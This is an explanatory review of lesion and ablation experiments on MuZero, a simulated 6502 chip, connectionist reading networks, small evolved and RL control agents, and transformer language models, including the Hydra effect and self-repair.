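| Humanoid | 77.3 | 86.2 | 87.7 | 12.3 |
| Sokoban | 69.4 | 0.0 | 88.1 | 11.9 |
| Ms. Pacman | 46.0 | 57.7 | 92.5 | 7.5 |
| Cheetah | 88.8 | 75.7 | 94.8 | 5.2 |
| Minipacman | 67.6 | 104.9 | 96.8 | 3.2 |
| Hero | 91.9 | 109.4 | 100.3 | −0.3 |
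| Median | 68.5 | 66.7 | 90.3 | 9.7 |

Most of the benefit comes from search during training. Using search in both ways during training raises the median from 46.7 to 90.3, and searching at test time adds only the last 9.7 points. This makes sense because the policy network is trained to imitate the search, so by the end it can often play nearly as well without searching. Schrittwieser and colleagues had already noticed that MuZero played Atari well when it chose moves with the policy network alone.

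The full agent and Learn+Data train in the same way, so comparing them measures the effect of removing search after training. The effect varies a lot between tasks. In Go, the win rate against Pachi, a strong amateur-level program, falls from 72% to 40%. The score in Acrobot falls from 620 to 203, while the score in Hero doesn't fall.

The planner's contribution in MuZero therefore differs for each use and changes with the task. In Ms. Pacman, removing search from a trained agent lowers its score by 7.5 points, and also removing search from the choice of training moves lowers it by another 46.5 points. Someone who tested only the first change might wrongly conclude that planning hardly matters in this game. In Acrobot, most of the score depends on searching at test time.

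The formula for interaction from the maze example also applies here, with the two training uses of search in place of the memory and the planner. The medians give $90.3 - 68.5 - 66.7 + 46.7 = 1.8$, which is close to zero, and Hamrick and colleagues also detected no interaction in a statistical test. Individual tasks can still show one. In Sokoban, choosing training moves by search adds 18.7 points when search also supplies the targets. Without those targets the agent solves nothing, so choosing moves by search can't have added anything, and the interaction must be at least 18.7.

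One-Step's model learned to predict only one step ahead, while the models in the other variants learned to predict five, so part of the gap between One-Step's 46.7 and the other results may come from their better models. All the variants also used settings tuned for the full agent, as in the Rainbow experiments. One-Step still looks one move ahead, but Schrittwieser and colleagues removed the search completely on Ms. Pacman and trained the network with Q-learning instead. The resulting agent learned more slowly than MuZero and ended far below it, although the switch to Q-learning also changed what the network predicts.

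### How much lookahead the training needs

Hamrick and colleagues next limited how far ahead the search could look during training, keeping the number of simulations fixed, and scored the policy network without any search. In most tasks, depth made little difference. Even in Sokoban and Go, which people usually think of as tests of deep calculation, agents trained with a two-step search played reasonably well.

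Looking more than two steps ahead still helped in some environments. In Go, the rank correlation between depth and score was 0.96, where 1 would mean the score always rose with depth. Ms. Pacman, Acrobot and Sokoban also benefited from deeper trees, with correlations between 0.5 and 0.6. In Minipacman the correlation was −0.88, so looking further ahead made the agent worse.

A likely reason shallow search does so well is that a two-step search ends with an estimate from the value network, which is meant to summarise the rest of the game. If the estimate is good, the search gains little by playing the game out.

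The number of simulations per move had a much stronger effect. Using more simulations during training helped in every task up to a point, but too many made several agents worse. In Ms. Pacman, Hamrick and colleagues found that two simulations per move could be enough to learn well, and Schrittwieser and colleagues trained an effective agent with six, fewer than the game's eight possible actions.

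In another experiment, the search used the formula above only for its first step and then sampled moves from the policy network. This made no clear difference outside Go, so a much simpler planner could be enough for training on most of these tasks. Hamrick and colleagues suggest that popular test environments, possibly including Sokoban, may not require much sophisticated reasoning, so the result may partly reflect the choice of tasks.

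### Planning in unfamiliar situations

A common argument for planning is that it should help an agent in unfamiliar situations, because an agent with a model can work out a new route when the maze changes and one that has only memorised good moves can't. Hamrick and colleagues tested this by training Minipacman agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes and then placing them in new ones.

With the learned model, more search helped very slightly up to 125 simulations per move, and beyond that the scores dropped sharply. Replacing the learned model with the game's own simulator, which makes no mistakes, helped more, especially for agents that had seen few mazes. But the scores levelled off far below those of agents that had trained on the new kind of maze, because a perfect model couldn't make up for policy and value networks that hadn't been trained on it. With 3,125 simulations, the scores began to fall.

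Extra search wasn't much use in familiar situations either. Across seven tasks (all but Go), agents with 625 simulations per move scored a median of 4.7 points below the same agents at their usual budget. With the perfect simulator instead, agents typically gained about 2 points. The score in Ms. Pacman more than doubled with the simulator, but it includes information a player can't see, such as when the ghosts will stop being edible.

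The result was again different in Go, where Schrittwieser and colleagues gave a trained agent up to ten seconds per move, a hundred times as long as in training, and it matched AlphaZero, which uses a perfect model. *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (Guei, Ju and colleagues, 2024) found a similar split. Its agents for Go and Gomoku (five in a row) kept improving with more simulations, while those for Breakout and Ms. Pacman got worse once the search reached thousands of simulations.

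### Resetting the value or policy network

The experiments so far mostly retrain MuZero or change its search. In *Uncovering brain-wide planning strategies with deep RL*, Andrews, Garibbo and colleagues (2025) instead lesioned the networks that guide the search. They trained MuZero on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. They then reset either the value network or the policy network to random weights, left the rest of the agent unchanged, and tested it on puzzles that started close to the goal, at a moderate distance or far away. They also varied the number of search simulations.

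Resetting the value network made little difference on the close and moderate puzzles. On the far ones, the agent made about ten times as many errors, and it needed many more simulations to do as well as before. Resetting the policy network increased illegal and unproductive moves at every distance, and performance became more than ten times worse. With enough extra simulations, this agent also performed as well as the undamaged one.

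Both results fit the way the search works. If the goal is a few moves away, simulations can reach it and find the reward directly. If it is further away, the simulations stop short and the search has to rely on the value network. The policy network matters at every distance because it determines which moves the search tries first. But the policy term in the formula shrinks as the search visits a move more often, so a long search can gradually correct for a poor policy.

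The lesion also gives the agent misleading information. A network with random weights still produces outputs, so the damaged agent favors certain moves or values positions arbitrarily. An agent whose policy network rated all moves equally, or whose value network gave every position the same value, might have performed better.

Andrews and colleagues compare the value network lesion to damage in the human prefrontal cortex, and the policy network lesion to damage in the cerebellum. In a 1995 study by Goel and Grafman, people with prefrontal damage performed about as well as healthy people on the Tower of Hanoi problems they solved, but solved fewer of the complex ones. In a 1992 study by Grafman and colleagues, people with a shrunken cerebellum took longer and solved fewer problems overall.

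The first match is weak evidence, because almost any partial damage to a problem solver will show up first on the hardest problems. The second depends on treating simulations as time, which is reasonable. But the agent without its value network also needed more simulations on the far puzzles, so slowness isn't specific to losing the policy network. The comparison also uses different measurements, with errors and simulations for the agent, and problems solved and time taken for the patients.

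Neuropsychologists usually want a double dissociation before they assign different functions to two brain regions, in which damage to one region impairs task A but spares task B, and damage to the other does the reverse. The MuZero lesions show only half of this. There are puzzles on which the policy network matters and the value network hardly does, but none on which the policy network hardly matters. The same pattern could arise if resetting the policy network did more damage overall.

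Andrews and colleagues call their results preliminary and say it's unclear whether the match extends to other tasks. They also lesioned only one trained model, which may not be typical. The analogy is a reasonable source of hypotheses about patients, but so far it isn't much evidence about what either brain region does.

### What the learned model and the policy network contribute

MuZero's dynamics function is supposed to work as a model of the game. He, Moerland and colleagues (2024), in *What Model Does MuZero Learn?*, tested how well it does this job. They trained 30 agents on Cart Pole (balancing a pole on a cart), 30 on Lunar Lander and 20 on Breakout. Because MuZero's model doesn't try to predict screens, they checked whether it predicts rewards. For a sequence of $h$ actions, they measured the error

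$$\left|\sum_{k=0}^{h-1}\gamma^k r_{t+k} - \sum_{k=0}^{h-1}\gamma^k \hat r_{t+k}\right|$$

where $r$ is the actual reward at each step and $\hat r$ is the reward that the model predicts.

Over short horizons, the model predicted the results of the agent's own policy almost perfectly. The errors grew as the horizon approached the number of steps used in training, which was ten in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander and five in Breakout. He and colleagues also compared all possible short action sequences and found larger errors for those the agent was less likely to take. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, models from early in training also gave inaccurate predictions for the better policies that the same agents learned later. This limits what planning can discover, because a search can't find a better policy if the model predicts that it will do badly.

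To see how much this matters, they removed the guidance of the policy and value networks from the search. They gave all actions equal probability and replaced the value network's estimates with random play inside the model. This search worked to some extent in Cart Pole, though much worse than the same search with a perfect model, and it failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. When they restored the policy network, planning did better than the policy network alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, but not in Breakout.

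In AlphaZero, the policy network saves time by directing the search towards promising moves. He and colleagues conclude that in MuZero it also keeps the search among moves that the agent often makes, which are the ones its model predicts well. In Cart Pole, they confirmed that the model's prediction errors were smaller for futures explored with the policy network's guidance than without it.

An experiment by Hamrick and colleagues suggests that the policy network protects the search from the value network's mistakes too. They replaced the tree search with a breadth-first search, which does not use the policy network. It tries every action at one depth before going deeper, then picks the action with the highest estimated value. Performance collapsed even when they used a perfect simulator instead of the model. In Sokoban, which has five actions, a search of five steps evaluates each action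 once, and choosing the one with the highest value was much worse than following the policy network. Because the simulator was perfect, the bad choices must have come from the value network, which is probably least accurate for moves that the agent rarely makes.

These failures seem to conflict with the Tower of Hanoi result, where extra simulations made up for a useless policy network. The size of the puzzle may explain the difference. A tower of three discs has only 27 positions, so an agent can practise all of them, leaving few unfamiliar positions where its model could go wrong. Lunar Lander has a continuous range of positions and speeds, so an agent can't practise them all. If this is right, disabling the policy network makes the search less efficient in both tasks, but in Lunar Lander it also leaves the search more exposed to errors in the model.

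The search can also compensate for some errors. Guei and colleagues found that in Go the value estimates became less accurate as the model looked further ahead, but some were too high and others too low, so their average was much more accurate than a single estimate. Since the search chooses moves by averages, it can play well with a poor model. Averaging doesn't remove errors that are all too high or all too low, and in Breakout and Ms. Pacman accumulated errors may be why very large searches hurt play.

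MuZero's policy network makes up for some of the model's weaknesses, and the search makes up for others. Designers label a component "model" or "policy" according to what they intend it to do, but it may do something different in the trained agent. He et al. speculate that MuZero's model may matter less for planning than for giving the policy and value networks a richer representation of the game.

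Guei and colleagues also examined that representation directly. They trained versions of MuZero with an added decoder, a network that turns hidden states back into pictures. The decoded Go positions were clear for a few steps ahead but blurry after twenty. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break bricks, the decoded pictures sometimes lacked the ball even for the current screen, before the model had predicted anything. The agent still averaged 359 points, close to the 383 of a version without the decoder. Either the agent plays Breakout without recording the ball's exact position, or its hidden state holds that position in a form the decoder failed to read.

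## Damaging a finished system part by part: a console chip and an evolved game player

Nobody fully knows how a trained MuZero network works, so nobody can check whether conclusions drawn from lesioning it are correct. Engineers divided the computer chip into parts and know what each part does, so they can check lesion results against the design. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, lesioned a chip to see whether the results would recover the engineers' decomposition.

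### Lesions in a chip with a known design

The chip was the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I computer and, in a nearly identical version, in the Atari games console. An earlier project had used acid to remove the casing from several of these chips, photographed the silicon under a microscope and worked out the connections between the chip's 3,510 active transistors, which are small switches that electrical signals turn on or off. The project's simulation of the chip is accurate enough to run the original games.

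Jonas and Kording treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as three behaviours of one animal. They damaged one transistor at a time by forcing its input high, which kept it switched on. Then they checked whether the console still drew the first frame of each game.

| Games that failed to start | Number of transistors | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,565 | 45% |
| One | 186 | 5% |
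| Two | 200 | 6% |
| All three | 1,560 | 44% |

(The published counts add up to one more than the number of transistors.)

A transistor that only Donkey Kong needs does nothing peculiar to that game, and Jonas and Kording call it "grossly misleading" to think of such a transistor as a "Donkey Kong transistor". No part of the chip is for any particular game. The games are lists of instructions in memory, which the processor fetches and carries out one after another. A decoder turns each instruction into signals that switch other parts on and off, registers hold the numbers in use, and an arithmetic unit adds and subtracts them. The arithmetic unit contains one-bit adders, which are made of logic gates, and each gate is made of a few transistors.

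A transistor can still matter to only one of three games. Suppose a stuck transistor makes the chip get a subtraction wrong whenever the result is negative. If Donkey Kong does such a subtraction before its first frame and the other two games don't, only Donkey Kong fails. But the transistor is part of the subtraction circuit, so any other program that needed a negative result would fail too. If the test had included a fourth game, some of the 186 transistors that mattered to only one game would probably have mattered to two.

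The two large groups are no easier to interpret. If all three games fail, the transistor does something that all three need to start, which could be almost anything. A transistor may still matter even if no game fails. The simulated console had no working joystick and ran too slowly for anyone to play, so the test missed any circuit that a game needs only later. The test would also miss a transistor that is normally on at the important moments, because being stuck on would change nothing then.

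Recording the chip's activity also gave a misleading picture of what its transistors do. Jonas and Kording found transistors whose switching rate depended strongly on the brightness of the last pixel drawn, but they knew from the chip's design that the five they plotted were not directly connected with brightness. The rates probably differed because the game was at different stages.

### Better behaviours, better units

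Jonas and Kording note that starting a game uses many parts of the chip, so damage to very different circuits has the same result, a missing picture. If they had run a program that repeated one operation, such as addition, the harmful lesions would have pointed much more directly to the circuits for that operation.

Damaging larger pieces might also have helped. In a thought experiment from Brown's *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* (2014), a neuropsychologist examines a hundred hammer-damaged computers and finds that those with faulty video all have damage to the video card. She correctly concludes that the card is necessary for video. Her method works here because a video card's job matches a behaviour she can observe. Jonas and Kording accept that removing the console's whole graphics chip might similarly show roughly where the graphics come from, but they don't think this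 would count as understanding, because it wouldn't explain how the chip produces them.

But choosing the right behaviour or unit usually requires already knowing part of the answer. Someone who knows that processors contain adders can look for one, and Jonas and Kording say that better theories of this kind are the most obvious thing that would have helped. A trained network doesn't come with a list of likely parts to look for.

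Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, instead attributed much of the problem to damaging one element at a time. They tested combined lesions on a small game-playing network, described below, but not on the chip. Combined lesions might show that two transistors belong to the same gate, but they wouldn't show what the gate is for if the only measurement is whether a game starts.

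One can also object that brains and neural networks aren't much like processors. They often keep working, a little worse, after losing some parts, whereas removing any one of almost half the chip's transistors stopped every game. Jonas and Kording agree that people should be careful about generalising from the chip, but they see little reason to expect the same methods to work better on a brain.

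The chip is mixed evidence for the strong thesis about decomposition. It is a very clear case of a decomposable system, and people understand it by dividing it into parts, yet the lesions didn't reveal those parts. A trained agent may therefore have components even if lesions fail to reveal them.

### Double dissociation

Some of the chip results also look like strong evidence for specialised parts. Disabling one transistor stops only Donkey Kong, and disabling another stops only Space Invaders. This is a double dissociation, a pattern that was only half present in the MuZero lesions, and a neuropsychologist might infer from it that each game has a separate mechanism.

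This inference is reasonable within limits. Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson (2024), in *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network*, explain it with a damaged knee. Someone with a bad knee may be able to walk but not run, because running demands more of the knee, even though both use it. If a second person could run but not walk, the difference in difficulty couldn't explain both cases, and separate mechanisms would be a natural explanation.

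*Connectionist Neuropsychology* (Bullinaria, 2005) describes a well-known example from reading. One patient, KT, could read all regular words and made-up words but only 47% of irregular words, such as "pint", which doesn't rhyme with "mint". Another, WB, could read 90% of real words but not even the simplest made-up ones. Many researchers concluded that people have one module for looking up whole words and another for applying spelling rules.

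Damage to a single mechanism could explain some double dissociations. Suppose a mildly injured patient scores 80% on task 1 and 50% on task 2, while a severely injured patient scores 10% and 40%. The first patient does better on task 1 than on task 2, and the second does the reverse, but the first outscores the second on both tasks. One damaged mechanism could therefore account for all four scores if performance on task 1 holds up well under mild damage and collapses under severe damage. Bullinaria calls this a resource artefact. Pairs of patients who each outscore the other on one of the tasks, such as KT and WB, are better evidence for separate mechanisms.

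### A reading network without word modules

Even this stronger pattern doesn't require a module for each task. Plaut showed this in *Double dissociation without modularity* (1995) by lesioning a neural network that he and Tim Shallice had built to pronounce words by way of their meanings.

The network learned 40 words. Its 32 letter units fed ten hidden units, which fed 98 units for features of meaning. A second set of hidden units connected the meaning units to 61 units for speech sounds. Ten "clean-up" units exchanged signals with the meaning units and turned a roughly correct pattern of meaning into the exact one. Concrete words had more active features of meaning than abstract words.

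The network mainly lost abstract words when Plaut cut connections between the letters and the first hidden units, and mainly lost concrete words when he cut connections to the clean-up units. Each deficit also occurs in human patients. Patient CAV read 55% of abstract words and 36% of concrete words, while PW read 13% of abstract words and 67% of concrete words.

Bullinaria attributes the network's behaviour to how much each kind of word depends on the clean-up units. Concrete words have rich meanings and rely heavily on these units, while abstract words have sparser meanings and depend more on the direct connections. Every word passes through both the units and the connections, so it would be wrong to infer from the lesions that the network has one module for abstract words and another for concrete words.

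Random lesions of the same size in the same place also had different effects and could even produce opposite deficits. Plaut took this as a warning about studies of single patients.

It's debatable whether this network has no modules. Bullinaria thinks the disagreement is mostly about the word "module" and would prefer that people stopped using it. The clean-up units have an identifiable function, correcting patterns of meaning, so they are a module under a generous definition. But even when damage selectively impairs one behaviour, such as reading abstract words, we can't infer that the network has a module for that behaviour. The same inference fails for the chip, because it has many modules but none is specific to Donkey Kong.

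Bullinaria also warns that small networks can produce double dissociations by accident. When a network has few hidden units, each may have such a large effect that removing it ruins performance on an arbitrary set of items. He and Nick Chater found that these double dissociations turned into single ones as they made their networks larger. Damage to the large networks always impaired performance less on items that followed a common pattern than on exceptions, if both were equally frequent in training. To avoid the accidental effects, they needed tens or even hundreds of times as many hidden units as the task required.

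Malharin and colleagues repeated Plaut's experiment in a simpler network with no hidden units, where letters connect directly to meanings and the meaning units connect to one another. They trained ten networks on 80 words, made ten copies of each and cut between 10% and 80% of one set of connections at random. Cutting letter-to-meaning connections usually hurt abstract words more, but at every level of damage it hurt concrete words more in some networks. Cutting connections among the meaning units almost always hurt concrete words more.

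They count the first result as a double dissociation from damage to a single set of connections. Their criterion is lenient because it requires only one network on each side, however small the difference. Among 100 randomly damaged networks, a few will often fall on the less common side by chance. The difference between the two sets of connections is more convincing, and it shows a partial division of labour that nobody designed.

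Chater concludes that a double dissociation can't serve as a general rule for discovering modules, but that lesions can still rule out theories. If no model in a class can reproduce even a single dissociation, that is evidence against the class.

### Lesions in trained control agents

Reinforcement learning agents can produce double dissociations too. In *How Do You Act?*, Meyes, Schneider and Meisen (2020) trained agents on three control tasks. Each agent chose its actions using a network with 400 units in its first hidden layer and 300 in its second. The experimenters then fixed the output of a block of neighbouring units at zero and had the agent try its task again. The blocks covered between 5% and 90% of a layer.

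| Task | Damage to the first layer | Damage to the second layer |
|---|---|---|
| Balance a pole on a cart | Generally no effect up to 50% of units | Sharp loss from small lesions |
| Swing up a pole on a cart, then balance it | Gradual loss | Sharp loss from small lesions |
| Swing up a pendulum, with no cart | Gradual loss | Marginal effect up to a third of units |

The first and last rows form a double dissociation. Meyes and colleagues suggest that the first layer represents how to swing the pole up and the second how to control the cart. That fits the table, but the agents learned the three tasks separately. The comparison is therefore between different networks, and their first layers may not divide up the work in the same way. Lesioning one network that had learned all three tasks would be a better test. The researchers say it isn't clear what their results imply for other networks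 and tasks.

Some lesions raised the agent's score. Meyes and colleagues think some units may compete with one another, so removing one side helps.

How the agents failed was more informative than their scores. On the second task, the intact agent swings the pole up, steadies it and then balances it with quick movements of the cart. While it balances the pole, its network alternates between two patterns of activity, one for each direction of movement. After one lesion in the first layer, the agent swung the pole up, held it briefly, dropped it and tried again. After a lesion in the second layer, the pole fell and then spun at high speed until the end of the episode. Both damaged agents earned about half the normal score.

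### An evolved player of Space Invaders

Fakhar and Hilgetag chose a much smaller agent, with 19 neurons, so they could lesion it far more thoroughly. It plays Space Invaders, in which the player moves along the bottom of the screen and shoots at descending aliens. A separate network, which they left undamaged, compresses each frame into six numbers. The agent receives these numbers for two frames, so it can tell which way the laser shots are moving. Twelve of its neurons receive these inputs, and six are outputs that represent the possible actions.

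They produced the agent with an evolutionary algorithm that breeds new networks from the best players, changing which neurons are connected and how strongly. They ran the algorithm 32 times and kept the network with the highest score, 1,300 points, but its average was only 337. Random play averages 148 and a human player 1,652, so the agent had learned something but was still a weak player. When it received random noise instead of the game, it scored 175.

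The experimenters first damaged one element at a time and averaged the results of more than 8,000 games for each lesion. They removed a neuron by cutting all its connections, and they also cut each of the network's 51 connections separately.

Removing either of two input neurons, labelled −1 and −9, did the most damage, while removing most of the others, including neuron 0, made little difference. Yet cutting neuron 0's connection to itself did more damage than cutting any other single connection. Removing neuron 0 cuts that connection and ten others, but it did far less damage than cutting that connection alone.

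### A connection that cancels another

The explanation is that neuron 0 stands for taking no action. Input neuron −4 strongly excites neuron 0, but neuron 0 also inhibits itself, which keeps its activity low, so the system takes other actions instead. One of the most frequent is the action of neuron 4, which input neuron −1 drives.

When Fakhar and Hilgetag cut the self-connection, nothing suppressed neuron 0. Input −1 tends to be weak when input −4 is strong, so neuron 4's activity fell while neuron 0 dominated. The agent chose to do nothing far too often, and its score collapsed. Cutting only the connection from −4 to neuron 0 was harmless, because the self-connection then had little activity to suppress. Cutting both connections restored the agent's play, because neuron 0 no longer received the input that had made it dominate. Removing neuron 0 entirely also cuts both connections.

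Neuroscientists call this a paradoxical lesion effect, in which a second lesion repairs the deficit that the first one caused. In 1966, James Sprague described cats that had lost visual cortex on one side and ignored objects on the opposite side until a second lesion, in the midbrain, restored their responses. One theory is that the second lesion removes inhibition from a competing region, which is close to what happened in the game player.

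A simplified calculation shows how the choice of measure affects the ratings of the two connections. Suppose the agent scores 340 when it plays normally and an arbitrary 100 when it freezes.

| Connections left in place | Score |
|---|---|
| Both | 340 |
| Only the self-connection | 340 |
| Only the input from −4 | 100 |
| Neither | 340 |

Single lesions give a loss of 240 for the self-connection and 0 for the input from −4. The Shapley values are

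$$\phi_{\text{self}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(340-340) + \tfrac{1}{2}(340-100) = 120$$

$$\phi_{\text{input}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(100-340) + \tfrac{1}{2}(340-340) = -120$$

and the interaction is $340 - 340 - 100 + 340 = 240$. Fakhar and Hilgetag found the same pattern in the real agent. The self-connection had a high positive value, the input from −4 had a large negative one, and the pair had the strongest positive interaction of any they measured.

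In the maze example, a positive interaction meant that a memory and a planner could do something together that neither could do alone. Here the two values add to zero, and the agent plays just as well with neither connection as with both. The self-connection is valuable only because the other connection does harm. Fakhar and Hilgetag point out that evolution could have removed the harmful input instead of adding something to cancel it.

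### Scoring combinations of lesions

There are 524,288 possible combinations of the 19 neurons and more than two quadrillion of the 51 connections, so Fakhar and Hilgetag tested a sample of about 70,000 different combinations. They removed the neurons one by one in 1,000 random orders, did the same for the connections, and averaged each element's effect on the score. This method is called multi-perturbation Shapley value analysis (MSA).

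MSA ranked neuron 0 first among the neurons, even though removing it from the intact agent has little effect. This can happen because removal from the intact agent accounts for only one nineteenth of a neuron's Shapley value. The rest comes from removing the neuron from agents that have already lost others.

Fakhar and Hilgetag trace neuron 0's high rank to its self-connection. Their explanation works well for the connections but is less convincing for the neuron as a whole. Removing neuron 0 also removes its input from −4, so the freezing they describe shouldn't occur with or without the neuron. Presumably something else makes neuron 0 useful to agents that lack other neurons, but the paper doesn't identify it.

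Fakhar and Hilgetag also describe the ranking from single lesions as biased, although it had passed what looked like an independent check. The single lesions that lowered the score most also tended to change the correlations between neurons' activity most. They regard this agreement as false reassurance. The Shapley values showed no such relationship with the changes in correlation.

"Biased" is probably too strong, though. The intact agent can do without neuron 0 and does need the self-connection. MSA instead measures what an element contributes on average to agents with random damage, many of which probably play very badly. Unlike the chip, this agent has no known design against which to judge a ranking. After MSA had highlighted the two connections, looking at the neurons' activity during a game solved the puzzle. Fakhar and Hilgetag acknowledge that a Shapley value doesn't reveal what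 an element computes, and they recommend single lesions for testing specific hypotheses rather than for mapping functions.

They then searched all pairs of connections for other paradoxical effects, in which one connection lowered the score on average when the other was cut but raised it when the other was intact. They found a handful, mostly among pairs with a positive interaction. The most prominent pair was neuron 0's self-connection and its input from −4. The exact number of pairs means little, because it depends on an arbitrary cut-off and on estimates from only 100 random orders.

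These results come from one network of 19 neurons that plays its game poorly. They show that paradoxical effects can arise in a very simple circuit without any relearning. How common such effects are in larger networks, or in networks that learn by gradual changes to their weights, is an open question.

### From evolved foragers to larger networks

The idea of analysing many combined lesions grew out of earlier work on evolved agents. In 2003 Aharonov and colleagues introduced functional contribution analysis, which they tested on small networks that had evolved to control simulated agents. They gave each neuron a contribution $c_i$ and looked for a single rising curve $f$ that would predict the score of any damaged agent from the neurons it still had:

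$$\text{score} \approx f\Bigl(\sum_{i \text{ intact}} c_i\Bigr)$$

The fitted contributions predicted the effects of combined lesions much better than single lesions did. Keinan and colleagues later replaced the fitted contributions with the Shapley value, which doesn't depend on finding a suitable curve. In 2006 they published versions of MSA that use sampling and applied them to food-gathering agents with up to 100 neural elements.

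Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, have since applied MSA to much larger networks. They began with networks that recognise handwritten digits using 200 hidden neurons. Some were trained with a penalty on large weights, a common way to prevent overfitting. Removing the 40 neurons with the highest Shapley values reduced the networks trained with the penalty to guessing, while those trained without it still got half the digits right. How much a network relies on a few neurons therefore depends partly on how it was trained.

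Dixit and colleagues also lesioned Mixtral 8x7B, a language model with 32 layers. Each layer contains eight subnetworks, called experts, and a router that selects which of them process each piece of text. They ranked all 256 experts by how much each contributed to doing arithmetic, identifying languages and naming capital cities. In the first layer, one expert mattered far more than the other seven, which they could remove together without a significant loss of performance.

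They tested the arithmetic ranking on a different set of problems, school math word problems, on which the intact model scored about 65%. Removing the 70 lowest-ranked experts lowered accuracy by 14%, and removing a single high-ranked expert lowered it by a similar amount. The model couldn't solve any of the problems after the top 40 experts were removed.

The rankings for different tasks also gave some information about what the experts do. In the first six layers, largely the same experts mattered for every task. In later layers, experts that mattered for one kind of arithmetic tended to matter for other kinds too, but not for identifying languages or recalling capitals.

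## Ablating parts of a language model that compensates for the damage

Mixtral, like most current language models, is a transformer. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. For each token it keeps a running total, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers that researchers call the residual stream. Every layer takes this total as input and adds two outputs to it. One comes from a set of attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and the other from a small network called an MLP. After $L$ layers the total is

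$$z^L = z^0 + \sum_{l=1}^{L}\left(a^l + m^l\right)$$

where $z^0$ represents the token itself, $a^l$ is the attention output of layer $l$ and $m^l$ is its MLP output. The model rescales this total and multiplies it by a fixed matrix to get a score, or logit, for each possible next token. A higher logit means a higher probability.

Because the outputs are added together, an experimenter can disable any head or layer by changing one term in the sum, and the model keeps running. The sum also shows how much each part adds to a particular token's logit, which is the part's direct effect. After an ablation, later layers take the altered sum as input, so their terms change too. The total effect of the ablation is the change in the logit, including the effect of these later changes.

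### The Hydra effect

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that for most layers of Chinchilla 7B, a 32-layer model from Google DeepMind, the total effect of removing the layer was smaller than its direct effect. The total effect should be at least as large, because the model loses what the layer added to the logit (the direct effect), and later layers that use its output may also work less well. They gave the model 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played professionally. On each prompt they disabled each attention layer and MLP layer in turn, by substituting its output from other prompts, and measured the logit of the token that the intact model rated most likely.

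In one example, disabling attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more than before, while the other attention layers hardly changed. This is called the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grows new heads. Some late MLPs also compensated. In the intact model, they lowered the logit of the leading token, which canceled part of what the attention layers added. After an ablation, they lowered it less.

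In the middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The MLPs' share grew with depth, and they provided nearly all of the compensation when the researchers disabled layer 23.

Earlier researchers had seen backup behaviour in GPT-2 Small and suspected that dropout caused it. Dropout is a training method that switches off random units, so the network learns not to depend on any one of them. Chinchilla 7B also shows backup behaviour but was trained without dropout, so something else must be responsible there. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training occasionally breaks parts of a network, which would favour networks that can cope with the loss.

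### How a large contribution can produce a small loss

In this invented example, the experimenter disables a head that adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct token.

| Part | Contribution before | Contribution after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disabled head | 0.50 | 0.00 | −0.50 |
| A later head | 0.10 | 0.25 | +0.15 |
| A later MLP | −0.35 | −0.20 | +0.15 |
| Everything else | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0.00 |
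| Logit of the correct token | 2.25 | 2.05 | −0.20 |

The head's direct effect on the logit is 0.5, but removing the head lowers the logit by only 0.2. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define self-repair as the difference between the change in the logit and the change in the head's direct effect, which here is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$. Ranking heads by this drop in the logit would place this one below a head with a direct effect of 0.3 and no self-repair.

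Half of the repair in the table comes from a head that partly replaced the disabled head's function, and half from an MLP that had been counteracting the disabled head. The loss in performance is the same in either case, so it can't be used to distinguish the two.

### Partial and noisy repair

McGrath and colleagues removed whole layers and used only factual prompts, while Rushing and Nanda disabled single attention heads and measured the results on ordinary text, using up to a million tokens per model. They found self-repair in several model families, including Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama, mostly in the later layers. The repair was incomplete on average, so removing a useful head usually still did some harm.

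For a single head, the amount of repair varied greatly from token to token, which the averages don't show. Sometimes the repair exceeded what the head had contributed, so the model did better without that head. For some heads in Pythia-410M, there was no clear relation between their direct effect on a token and the loss from removing them.

Part of the repair involves no other head or MLP. Before it calculates the logits, the model divides the running total by a scaling factor $S$ that depends on the total's size, a step called LayerNorm. Removing a head usually makes the total smaller, so the factor falls to some $S'$ and everything left in the total counts for more. If nothing else changes, the logit changes by

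$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

where $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. Suppose the logit is 10, the head contributed 0.5 and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The change is $0.2 - 0.51 = -0.31$, so a 2% difference in scale has hidden more than a third of the loss. Rushing and Nanda put LayerNorm's role at around 30%, though they describe this sometimes as a share of the repair and sometimes as a share of the head's direct effect, and they warn against treating it as precise.

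Within the MLPs, a few neurons often did much of the repair. In Llama-7B, whose MLP layers have 11,008 neurons each, a single neuron in the last layer made up for at least a tenth of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases examined. These neurons had often counteracted the head, and did so less after it was ablated. They also varied from prompt to prompt, so there was no fixed set of neurons to find and switch off.

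Rushing and Nanda think the damage to interpretability research is limited. Researchers can usually still tell which heads matter for a task, because a few heads matter far more than the rest and partial repair won't hide them. They are more likely to misjudge borderline heads.

### Backups and opposition

The best-known example of a backup is in GPT-2 Small, which completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Interpretability researchers call this task indirect object identification. A few "name mover" attention heads copy the right name, and when an experimenter disables them, later "backup" heads start copying it.

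Rushing and Nanda suggest that many heads can do the same job, and that the first one to do it leaves a signal that it is done. When the researchers gave the backup heads the residual stream that the name movers normally receive, the backups began to copy names. However, heads that do some very common jobs, such as attending to the previous token, don't seem to have backups.

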